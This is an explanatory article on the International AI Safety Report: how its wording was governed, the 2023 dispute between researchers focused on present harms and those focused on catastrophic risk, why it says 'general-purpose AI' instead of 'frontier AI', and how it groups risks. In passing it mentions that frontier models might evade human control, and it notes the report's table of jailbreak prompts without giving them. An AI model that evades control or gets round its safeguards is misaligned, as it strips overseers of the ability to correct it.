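# The Wording of the International AI Safety Report, 2024–2025

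## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decided its wording?

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes published research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and what methods exist for preventing it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, chairs the work. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on the drafts. Britain commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. All three cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example.

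Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* explains that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that sums up climate research for governments. But AI researchers in 2023 were arguing in public, often angrily, over which dangers deserved attention at all. Some readers were going to think the writers had taken a side, whatever they called the technology and however they grouped its risks or described disagreements among experts.

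### The dispute of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" its signatories asked. They included Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

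The other camp had already responded to the March letter, which cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. On 31 March, the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to being associated with the letter. "The harms from so-called AI are real and present," they wrote, citing the exploitation of workers, data theft, a surge in synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that these harms came from the actions of people and corporations, so regulation should target those people and corporations. They attributed the talk of losing control of AI to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

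The disagreement was partly about facts, chiefly how capable the systems would become and how soon, but more about which risks should get attention. Present-harm researchers, who give priority to harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, suspected that every headline about extinction helped a company avoid scrutiny for what it was already doing. Catastrophic-risk researchers, who give priority to possible large-scale disasters, replied that waiting for proof of a disaster would mean acting too late to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, added that societies can manage several risks at once. If he was right, much of the quarrel was unnecessary. But ministers' time and research money are limited, and present-harm researchers had some reason to think they were losing out on both.

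People had long sorted the two camps into "near-term" and "long-term", and by 2023 the labels did more harm than good. "Long-term" suggested a remote problem, even though some people in that camp expected dangerous systems within ten years, and it also brought longtermism to mind. "Near-term" suggested a problem that would soon pass, which is a poor description of discrimination. In a 2020 paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone had argued more carefully that the labels ran together four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Neither label fits a researcher who studies today's systems and worries about what they will have done to democracy in fifty years. Prunkl later became one of the two lead writers of the 2026 report. Neither label heads a chapter in the 2025 or 2026 report, though that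 alone is no evidence of why the writers avoided them.

The dispute reached governments at the Bletchley summit, which Britain had focused on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day. On the opening day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London about who gets to call a threat existential. When an old man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

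### From "State of the Science" to a second edition

On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, the 29 countries present and the European Union agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the terms in about a page. Bengio would chair, assisted by a group of leading academics. The writers would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, keep to a "narrowly defined scope", and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The report was due by the next summit, about six months later.

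On 1 February 2024 ministers announced that they had "re-branded" the project as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. They gave no reason for the change. The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, with 75 contributing experts. The full version, due in the last quarter of 2024, came out on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, with 96 experts and a shorter name, the International AI Safety Report.

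Two shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The October update covered capabilities. Leading systems could by then complete over 60% of a set of real-world software engineering tasks, up from about 40% at the start of the year. The press release in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* adds that the figure had passed 70% since the writers finished the text. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the November update on safeguards found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

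Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition before the India summit, with over 100 experts involved. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out several topics that the 2025 report had covered, including bias and privacy.

### Who could change a word

The rules date from the day of the renaming. They are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. Paragraph 17, the most important, gives the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the report, the composition of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers.

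Each nation at Bletchley could nominate one member to the Expert Advisory Panel, and so could the UN. The Panel has to meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding, and its members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, but a member who still disagrees may ask for a note saying so, as Ireland's member did in 2024.

Official descriptions have sometimes overstated the Panel's role. The web page for the interim report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credits the Panel with overseeing the work. Bengio told the UK government's press office in February 2024 that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". Under the rules published that same day, however, nominees could only comment. In the 2026 report, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues state that the Panel gave "technical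 feedback only".

Comments can still change a text considerably. In the interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for its remarks on the full draft. In a statement published for the launch in the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Yi Zeng, China's nominee, was pleased that the writers had taken up "my major suggestions". The British government also supplies the secretariat, through its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Under the UK government's rules, these officials collate the Panel's comments, coordinate the edits that follow and advise the Chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience, so they work closely on the text even though they have no vote. As far as is known, nobody has published the drafts or the Panel's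 comments on them. An outsider therefore cannot trace a phrase back to the person who asked for it, and claims about why a given word was chosen are mostly inference.

Descriptions of who controls the wording also differ slightly. The rules give the Chair the last word, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says that the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content". Both descriptions could be accurate if Bengio, as Chair, seldom had to overrule anyone, which is plausible, though no public document confirms it. The difference matters somewhat because Bengio had taken a side in the 2023 dispute by signing both of the catastrophic-risk camp's public statements. He has tried to keep his roles separate, for instance by telling an interviewer, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, which opinions he was giving as an AI researcher and not as Chair.

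The IPCC works very differently, at least for the summary for policymakers, the part of its reports that most people read. Scientists write the long chapters, and governments accept these as a whole. For the summary, government delegates meet in a plenary session, go through the draft line by line and agree on every sentence by consensus. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, but they cannot keep a sentence that a government will not accept. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income group from the summary on cutting emissions, but the figures stayed in the longer report.

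Such a session takes a lot of time and makes the text somewhat less clear, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to disown it later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which concerns a separate UN body, would let an advisory council amend the language of the annual report by a two-thirds majority on each change, in order "to encourage political buy-in". Bengio's report has no such step, which made it faster to produce. Work on the 2025 report's text ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note at the front to say that the risk assessments should be read with those results in mind. The note also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the month the report was published. Thirty delegations would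 probably not have approved that note in time.

Before anyone started writing, governments settled the broad subject, the Chair and the schedule, and ruled out policy advice. Paragraph 11 of the UK government's principles says that reports "will not make policy recommendations", which repeats the terms of the commission, and Bengio describes the omission as something the writers did "as requested". The ban meant that the writers did not have to agree on policy, the hardest question. Two researchers who would never agree on a pause in AI training may well agree on a sentence about what a study found. However, the interim report ends by invoking the precautionary principle as a reason to "broker consensus" quickly and to spend more on work against the risks, which a strict reader could call a recommendation.

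Companies had the least access at the start. For the interim report, Bengio wrote, "We intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest." The writers still cited company research, marking each such reference with an asterisk. The exclusion was also incomplete, since Japan's nominee to the Panel, Hiroaki Kitano, was an executive at Sony. After the interim report was published, Bengio called for evidence from companies and civil society. The 2025 report lists reviewers from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, and from civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. OpenAI joined the list in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", then praises the "valuable input"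 of industry leaders in the next sentence. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control, which reviewers lacked because the Chair and writers could refuse the changes they requested.

### Both camps on the contributor lists

The rules also asked for experts "across a breadth of views", and the lists of contributors include people who disagreed with each other. The table shows eight people whose earlier work places them on one side or the other of the 2023 dispute. A dash means that the person is not listed as a writer or senior adviser for that edition.

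| Contributor | Known beforehand for | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deborah Raji | Audits of facial recognition; work on AI products that fail | Writer | Writer | – |
| Sayash Kapoor | Criticism of exaggerated claims about AI | – | Writer | Writer |
| Arvind Narayanan | The same, with Kapoor | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Alondra Nelson | The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
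| Stuart Russell | Warnings that machines with the wrong goals could escape control | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Public warnings of extinction | – | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Mantas Mazeika | Co-writing *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) | Writer | Writer | – |
| Paul Christiano | Research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | Senior adviser | – | – |

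This sorting is rough, because Kapoor and Narayanan are at least as much sceptics about forecasts of very powerful AI as they are campaigners against present harms, and most of the other contributors (economists, security researchers, privacy specialists) belong to neither camp. Still, the contributors hold a real range of views. Narayanan co-wrote a reply to the extinction statement that questioned whether extinction was an urgent priority, then served for three editions beside Russell, who had signed the statement. Christiano's stay was short because the US AI Safety Institute hired him in 2024. Raji and Mazeika, one from each side, are both absent from the 2026 list, so the turnover does not obviously favour either camp.

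The three lists leave out some of the most outspoken people of 2023, including the four authors who answered the March letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that spring for shutting down all large training runs. It is not known whether Bengio invited any of them. The report included people from both camps, but only those willing to sit on a committee with the other side, so the group was already selected for agreement.

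Being listed as a contributor committed a person to rather little, and contributors could stay even if they disliked a paragraph. They share the credit under the rules, but according to the disclaimer at the front of the 2025 report, the text does not represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", the Chair, or the governments that supported it.

Governments could also leave the Panel without much effect on the text. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed a nominee from the US Commerce Department among the Panel members. Bengio and colleagues do not include the United States in their list of the Panel for February 2026, but the second edition still came out.

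No government had to approve the report's wording, so "acceptable to all" means something different here than at the IPCC, where every government has agreed to every line of the summary. In the weakest sense, it means that people with opposed views let their names stand and that few Panel members asked to have a dissent noted. In a more demanding sense, it would mean that a researcher concerned with present harms and one concerned with catastrophic risks could each find their own concern stated fairly in the text, without having to grant that the other's came first.

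## Why does the report say "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI"?

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a report on "frontier AI", and six months later they received one on "general-purpose AI". Bengio could make the change because the rules gave him, as Chair, the final say on scope and wording. Neither the interim report nor the 2025 report gives a reason for dropping "frontier", and no known public statement from Bengio or the secretariat gives one either. The writers did explain why they limited themselves to general-purpose AI, but their explanation covers only why they left out narrow AI, meaning systems specialised for one task or a few similar ones. The same reasoning would have applied equally well to a report on "frontier AI".

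"General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a system can do, while "frontier" describes how it compares with the best systems of its day. In 2023 and 2024 the best systems were nearly all general-purpose, so the choice of term made little difference to which systems the report discussed most. It mattered more for mediocre general-purpose systems and excellent specialised ones. It also mattered to people who had spent 2023 arguing about the use of "frontier" in government documents.

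### How "frontier AI" came to suggest danger

*Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the history of the term, reports a search of news archives that found the first uses around 2018, several of them in Chinese media. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported a promise by Wan Gang, the science minister, to work on "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Wan meant research at the leading edge, and so did the Chinese academics who used the phrase in 2019 in articles on medicine and finance.

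*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published on 6 July 2023, made danger part of the meaning of "frontier AI". Markus Anderljung and his many co-authors, a few of them at OpenAI, applied the term to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Four days later, Anderljung and two colleagues wrote in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, that a frontier model might design chemical weapons, exploit holes in safety-critical software, produce persuasive disinformation at scale or evade human control.

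On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and used "frontier" differently. They defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition no longer included danger, and a model qualified by being more capable than its rivals. Taken literally, this excluded every existing model, which the companies presumably did not intend.

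The British government used both senses within a few weeks. In September it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, set up in April, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and explained the new name in terms of severe threats to public safety and global security. In October it used the companies' sense in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, where the term means "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different things and that "match or exceed" the best models of the day. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments at the summit agreed on 1 November, has nearly the same wording but adds "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm.

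The official definition of frontier AI already contained the words "general-purpose AI". Bengio knew this definition well, because he had sat on the panel that reviewed the British discussion paper. So had Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, all of whom became senior advisers on the interim report. They could take the term "general-purpose AI" from the sponsors' own definition and drop its ranking of models by capability.

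### "General-purpose AI" in European law

The term "general-purpose AI" was also used separately in EU lawmaking. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. This worked badly for a model that had no particular intended use and could be built into either product.

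In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks among member governments on the EU's AI Act, proposed an article on "general purpose AI systems". The article mostly exempted these systems, leaving the duties to whoever put one to a regulated use. In December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, the governments adopted a position that moved towards putting duties on the original developers. The European Parliament preferred "foundation model" for its main new obligations in June 2023, and the negotiators settled on "general-purpose AI model" that December.

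Article 3(63) of the final EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The article excludes models still in research or development that have not reached the market. The definition does not require a model to be dangerous or among the best of its day. The Act deals with the most powerful models through a further category, "systemic risk", a phrase that Bengio's report uses in another sense.

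By early 2024, both terms had political associations. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes "general-purpose AI" as a cornerstone of the EU's AI Act and "frontier AI models" as the anchor of the British summit. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, while work on the interim report was under way. The EU's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, Juha Heikkilä, came from DG Connect, the Commission department responsible for the Act. It is therefore quite possible that the EU influenced the choice of term, but no published document shows that it did, and the report's different meaning for "systemic risk" suggests that the writers did not feel obliged to follow European usage.

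### The case against "frontier", and the case for it

The first objection to reach ministers was about where the term "frontier AI" came from. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He added that OpenAI had coined the term, but uses from 2018 show that it had not. Stilgoe was closer to the truth about the meaning ministers had in mind, since their definitions came from a paper with OpenAI co-authors and from a group of four companies. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, pointed out that most of the paper's authors worked elsewhere.

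Other critics disliked the metaphor. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argued that the idea of open land for the taking had given Americans "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that AI could go the same way. The left-wing magazine Jacobin, which first published the essay, accused AI's owners in its introduction of using the frontiersman image to declare themselves "accountable to no one and no law". An opinion piece from before the summit, PoliticsHome's *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, linked the colonial association to the dispute over priorities, arguing that the threats "are not in the future, they are present today". Helfrich (2024), *The harms of terminology*, made the case against the term in an academic journal, *AI and Ethics*, and its subtitle urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'".

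It is hard to know how much harm the "frontier" metaphor does, since nobody seems to have shown that the word makes officials regulate more gently. There is some evidence that definitions affect policy in more ordinary ways. The Institute for Law & AI cites a study in which the choice of definition for "AI research" changed which country appeared to be ahead. The critics' stronger argument is probably that the word narrows attention. A government that announces a summit on frontier AI signals that it intends to look at the most advanced systems, which excludes others such as a benefits office's fraud detector.

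Anderljung's sense of the word also posed a problem for a scientific report. If frontier AI is by definition AI that could severely threaten public safety, then calling GPT-4 frontier AI would assume the answer to one of the questions the report was meant to examine. The interim report found "no strong evidence" that the general-purpose systems of the time posed a risk of helping people make biological weapons. The term "general-purpose" leaves such questions open. The British definition of October 2023 did too, but readers who met "frontier AI" in several documents that year could not easily tell which sense was meant.

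Still, "frontier" singles out the most advanced models, which "general-purpose" alone cannot do. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls it "very helpful if focusing on the most advanced models at a given moment", though it also warns against attending only to those models. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Washington think tank CSIS credited Britain with precision for limiting the scope to foundation models at the research frontier, a fairly small set. "General-purpose AI" covers every passable chatbot of the past few years without indicating how capable each one is. Making Science Public adds that "frontier" is probably good at attracting attention, because people can take it to mean either pioneering or perilous. That ambiguity is useful in the title of a summit but a drawback in a scientific synthesis.

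One weakness of the replacement term is that it sounds like "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The International AI Safety Report warns readers about this in both editions, and the interim report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept". The Institute for Law & AI nonetheless favours "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model" for many policy purposes. Such systems already exist, so nobody can dismiss the terms as science fiction, and neither term limits how capable a system might be.

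Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that there is no single thing called AI, and that rules for a chatbot that talks to children should differ from rules for an algorithm that sets prices. This objection would apply to both terms, but more strongly to "general-purpose AI" because the term is so broad: one model can power a homework helper, a legal search tool and a companion app. A possible reply is that these products share a model and therefore share its faults.

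### The reasons the writers gave

The interim report focuses on general-purpose AI because this kind of AI had advanced fastest, its risks were "less studied and understood", and the writers had limited time. The report also mentions the unprecedented interest that ChatGPT had aroused among the public and policymakers.

The January 2025 report no longer cited limited time as a reason for its scope. Bengio and his colleagues repeated that progress had been fastest in general-purpose AI and that its risks were less well understood, and they kept the same scope despite having eight more months and a larger team. Time may never have been the deciding reason. Or it may have been, and the experts later preferred to go deeper into the subject they had started on, as teams on large writing projects tend to do.

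In a Chair's note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that he was "confident" that limiting it to general-purpose AI "was the right decision", but that the variety of AI systems made it a challenge to define "any subgroup of AI cleanly". He promised that the next report, whatever its scope, would explain in more detail what it included and excluded.

The 2025 report partly fulfils that promise. The interim glossary had an entry for "frontier AI", which it attributed to the Bletchley summit, but none for "general-purpose AI". The 2025 glossary has both. The new introduction explains that "adapting" a model means training it further on a smaller dataset, prompting it in particular ways or building it into a larger system. It also states that a general-purpose model still counts as one after somebody has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks.

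But the new glossary entry does not quite match the new introduction. The glossary defines general-purpose AI as systems "designed to perform a wide range of tasks across various domains". In the introduction, a system can qualify by performing a wide range of "sufficiently distinct tasks" within a single domain, such as structural biology, and it only has to be able to perform them, whether or not it was designed to. A program that does many things in biology and nothing elsewhere therefore meets the introduction's definition but not the glossary's. The report evidently follows the introduction, since it includes such a program among its examples.

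None of this explains why "frontier" disappeared, and any explanation has to be a guess. Bengio may have wanted to avoid the objections to the word, but then it is odd that the glossary keeps a neutral entry for it. He may have wanted a term that Europeans could read alongside their own law. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the sponsors' definition already included "general-purpose", a term that implies no ranking or criticism of a system and still applies after a better one comes out.

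### The frontier inside the definition

The term "general-purpose AI" does not rank systems by capability, but the report limits its focus by capability a few lines later. "Within the domain of general-purpose AI," the 2025 report focuses on systems "at least as capable as today's most advanced general-purpose AI". The interim report has the same rule. "At least as capable as" means the same as "match or exceed", the British phrase for the frontier. On a strict reading, most of the analysis in both editions is therefore about frontier AI as the summit understood it.

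The 2025 glossary comes close to acknowledging this when it describes frontier AI as "a term sometimes used" for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced of the day. It adds that for the report's purposes, frontier AI "can be thought of as particularly capable general-purpose AI". Readers could therefore keep using the sponsors' word and know what it corresponded to in the report.

Some ministers continued to use the term "frontier AI". The UK government's web page for the interim report describes the work as building a shared understanding of "frontier AI risks" and, further down, as a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. In the 2025 report, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain wrote in their joint foreword that "our collective understanding of frontier AI systems has improved". Bengio's foreword, immediately before theirs, uses only "general-purpose AI". But the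 South Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho, whose country co-hosted the Seoul summit, had used "general-purpose AI" in 2024.

"General-purpose AI" and "frontier AI" could appear in the same volume because few systems fit one term but not the other. For those systems, the choice of term had consequences.

### Four systems put to the test

The table applies the 2023 summit's scope and the 2025 report's definition to four kinds of system. The summit's scope comes from a diagram in the British discussion paper. The diagram puts frontier AI and "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" in scope, and "low risk narrow systems" and "sub-frontier foundation models" out of scope.

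| System | Within the 2023 summit's scope? | General-purpose AI in the 2025 report? | In the focus of its analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Only if dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| A small chatbot from 2022 | No | Yes | No |
| A single-purpose hiring classifier | No | No | No |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, can handle text, images and speech, and Bengio and his colleagues named it as an example of general-purpose AI. It also shows how quickly a model can stop being at the frontier. When they listed language systems in the 2026 report, they included GPT-5 as the OpenAI model. GPT-4o was still just as general-purpose, but it was no longer the main focus of the analysis.

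A moving threshold of this kind never goes out of date, unlike the fixed one in American export controls in the 1990s. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second and then had to change it six times within a decade. The drawback of a moving threshold is that successive editions of the report cover different systems, so a finding that "general-purpose AI" has become more reliable, for example, or more useful to hackers, compares one set of products with another.

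In October 2023 the UK government classed AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow AI, because such systems "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks". Seven months later the interim report listed DALL·E 3 and a new version of AlphaFold, AlphaFold 3, as examples of general-purpose models. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and it cannot hold a conversation. It dealt with more kinds of molecule than the earlier version, so one could argue that its wider range justified the new label. DALL·E 3 was the same product as before, so its label changed only because the boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI had been redrawn.

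Bengio and colleagues later explained how the term applies to biology. They treat models trained to predict the structure of proteins as adaptable to a variety of tasks, because such models can also help to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules will attach to them, and to design cyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains of amino acids. This reading includes biological design tools, which can help to design new proteins and other biological agents. A stricter reading of "general-purpose" would have excluded some of the software that most worries people who study biological weapons.

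The British had included the same tools as dangerous narrow AI, giving "AI models for bioengineering" as their example. Bengio's approach has the advantage that nobody must decide whether a tool is dangerous before studying it. But it stretches the term "general-purpose" a long way, and the writers never say how many tasks are enough or how distinct they have to be. A recruitment package that ranks CVs, scores video interviews and predicts who will resign also does several tasks within one domain, yet the writers put biased hiring first in their list of harms from narrow AI. AlphaFold 3 also fits awkwardly with the focus on top systems. The writers list it between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as AI "at least as capable as" the most advanced, although it could not write prose. Presumably they meant as capable within its field.

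The small chatbot from 2022, by contrast, is general-purpose AI by any of the report's definitions, because it can translate, summarise and answer questions, though rather badly. It is not near the frontier, so the British diagram excludes it and Bengio's rule makes it marginal to the analysis. A criminal can still use it to write scam messages, and it can give a patient bad advice.

The broader term "general-purpose AI" helps here because the report can include evidence about older models without having to justify it. The 2025 report has a table of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. These methods had worked on systems when those systems were released, but the best systems of late 2024 mostly resisted them. A report strictly about frontier AI would have had less reason to include the table.

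The hiring classifier, a program that has learned from past applications to sort new ones into two piles, is narrow AI, so the report does not cover it. The British diagram has only two boxes for narrow systems, and the classifier presumably belongs in the one marked "low risk", since the other is for dangerous capabilities such as bioengineering. The EU's AI Act, however, lists software for recruiting and selecting staff among its *high-risk* uses. The labels differ because the British officials were thinking about threats to public safety and the European legislators about people's livelihoods and rights.

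Suppose the vendor now replaces the classifier with GPT-4o and instructs it only to sort applications. Under the 2025 definition, the product becomes a general-purpose AI system, because any system based on a general-purpose model counts as one. European law is stricter. Article 3(66) requires that the system itself be able to serve a variety of purposes, so the new product might not qualify even though the model inside it is general-purpose. The switch makes no difference to a rejected applicant. The report's rule can be defended because a bias in GPT-4o would turn up in every product built on it, whereas a bias in one vendor's classifier would affect only that vendor's customers. Even so, the definition depends on how a system was made rather than on its effects on people, which are what present-harm researchers mostly study.

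### What the scope leaves out

Besides hiring tools, the International AI Safety Report mentions car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as results of narrow AI that it does not address. It also leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, because such topics are "covered in other fora". Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that AI has many benefits, but confine themselves to identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them.

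Excluding narrow AI matters most to the dispute of 2023, because narrow systems have caused a large share of the documented harm. Making Science Public quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, who listed AI in policing, justice, job interviews, airport surveillance and automated passport checks. He said many of these systems had proved "both inaccurate and prejudiced" against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Most of them do one job, so they fall outside the report's definition, as do even the facial recognition systems that Deborah Raji audited before she joined the report's writers.

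Both editions address this objection, conceding that narrow AI "can pose significant risks" and saying that they use evidence about it throughout. For example, the interim report's summary on bias calls it "a well-evidenced problem" across AI systems of all kinds, and adds that nobody has yet solved it in general-purpose AI either. Here, years of research on single-purpose systems support a conclusion about chatbots. This is a fair use of the research, and it gives researchers who study present harms a place in the argument. But it gives ministers little help with the single-purpose systems that public bodies were still buying.

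The claim that the risks of general-purpose AI are "less studied" is also an odd reason to make it the subject of a literature review, since reviews usually cover subjects that have been studied a lot. Sharkey would have agreed with the premise. He said of discriminatory systems that "there is a lot of research on this", and concluded that governments should regulate them quickly. Bengio and his colleagues concluded instead that their own work would be most useful where officials had the least to go on. Both can be right, because a well-studied problem may need a law more than another report. But a government that bases its agenda on a report about poorly understood risks could easily neglect the well-understood ones, which was much of what the present-harm camp had feared from the start.

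The term "general-purpose AI" covers more of ordinary life than it did when Bengio chose it, because general-purpose models have been replacing single-purpose software in many products. The 2025 introduction already mentions search engines, legal databases and tools that support doctors' decisions. The definition still excludes many systems, and some of them, such as face scanners at borders, are unlikely to switch to general-purpose models.

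### "Emerging risks" and the return of the frontier

The 2025 report left the scope of later editions open. The 2026 report kept "general-purpose AI" as the name of its subject but restricted its scope to "emerging risks". Bengio now used the word "frontier" in his foreword, placing these risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". The ministers had stopped using it in theirs. The British foreword uses "AI", and the Indian one uses "general-purpose AI systems".

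The writers justify the change by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", such as misuse, problems of control and threats to cybersecurity. The Declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which the writers leave to other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. They also argue that officials find it hardest to choose between acting early and waiting for proof where scientific evidence is most limited, so a synthesis is most useful there. Bengio adds that the change followed "extensive consultation", but does not say who asked for it.

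This was a bigger change than the switch of nouns in 2024. The earlier editions used the frontier to decide which systems to cover, and could then discuss anything a system such as GPT-4o might do, including discriminating against job applicants, leaking personal data or using a great deal of electricity. The 2026 edition used the frontier to decide which risks to cover, and no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Researchers who study present harms therefore had more reason to object in 2026 than in 2025, although the report still used the term "general-purpose AI".

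The report does not apply the new test very strictly. It says that some emerging risks "are already materialising, with documented harms", though most people would not call such risks "emerging". It also keeps a section on AI-generated content and crime, which covers scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. People can produce such images with models much less capable than the best available at the time.

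## How does the report sort risks, and why into these three groups?

Bengio and his colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is when somebody uses AI to do harm on purpose. A malfunction is when the system goes wrong and causes harm that nobody intended. A systemic risk is one that comes from a whole society taking up the technology, where no single model or culprit accounts for the harm. The interim report, the 2025 report and the 2026 report all use these three groups. How soon a harm might arrive and how bad it might be don't affect which group it belongs to.

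The 2025 glossary has more formal definitions. Malicious use is "employing AI to intentionally cause harm". Malfunctioning is a system's failure "to operate as intended by its developer or user", so that it gives wrong or harmful answers or disrupts the work it is part of. Systemic risks are "broader societal risks" of developing and deploying general-purpose AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems". For example, if offices everywhere replace their junior staff with chatbots, many people lose their jobs even if every chatbot works well and no employer wishes the staff any harm. EU law defines systemic risks differently.

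In all three executive summaries, the writers list the groups without saying why they chose them. The 2025 report's chapter on risk management suggests one practical use. Bengio and his colleagues recommend thinking in terms of "defence in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. They add that this works against malfunctions and malicious use but is generally not enough for systemic risks. For example, a content filter can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but it can't stop employers from needing fewer copywriters. The group a risk belongs to therefore gives an official some idea of who has to act, which is a decent reason for the scheme, though the writers never give it as theirs.

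### Thirteen risks, established and emerging

The 2025 report has a section on each of 13 risks. The third column of the table comes from the key findings at the front, where Bengio and his colleagues list some harms that are "already well established" and others for which evidence is "gradually emerging". A dash means the risk is in neither list.

| Group | Risk | Key findings | State of the evidence in January 2025 |
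|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Established | Many reported incidents, no reliable statistics |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | – | Persuasive in experiments; wider effect disputed |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Emerging | AI could find some software flaws on its own; experts still did better |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Emerging | One system sometimes planned better than experts with internet access; much research classified |
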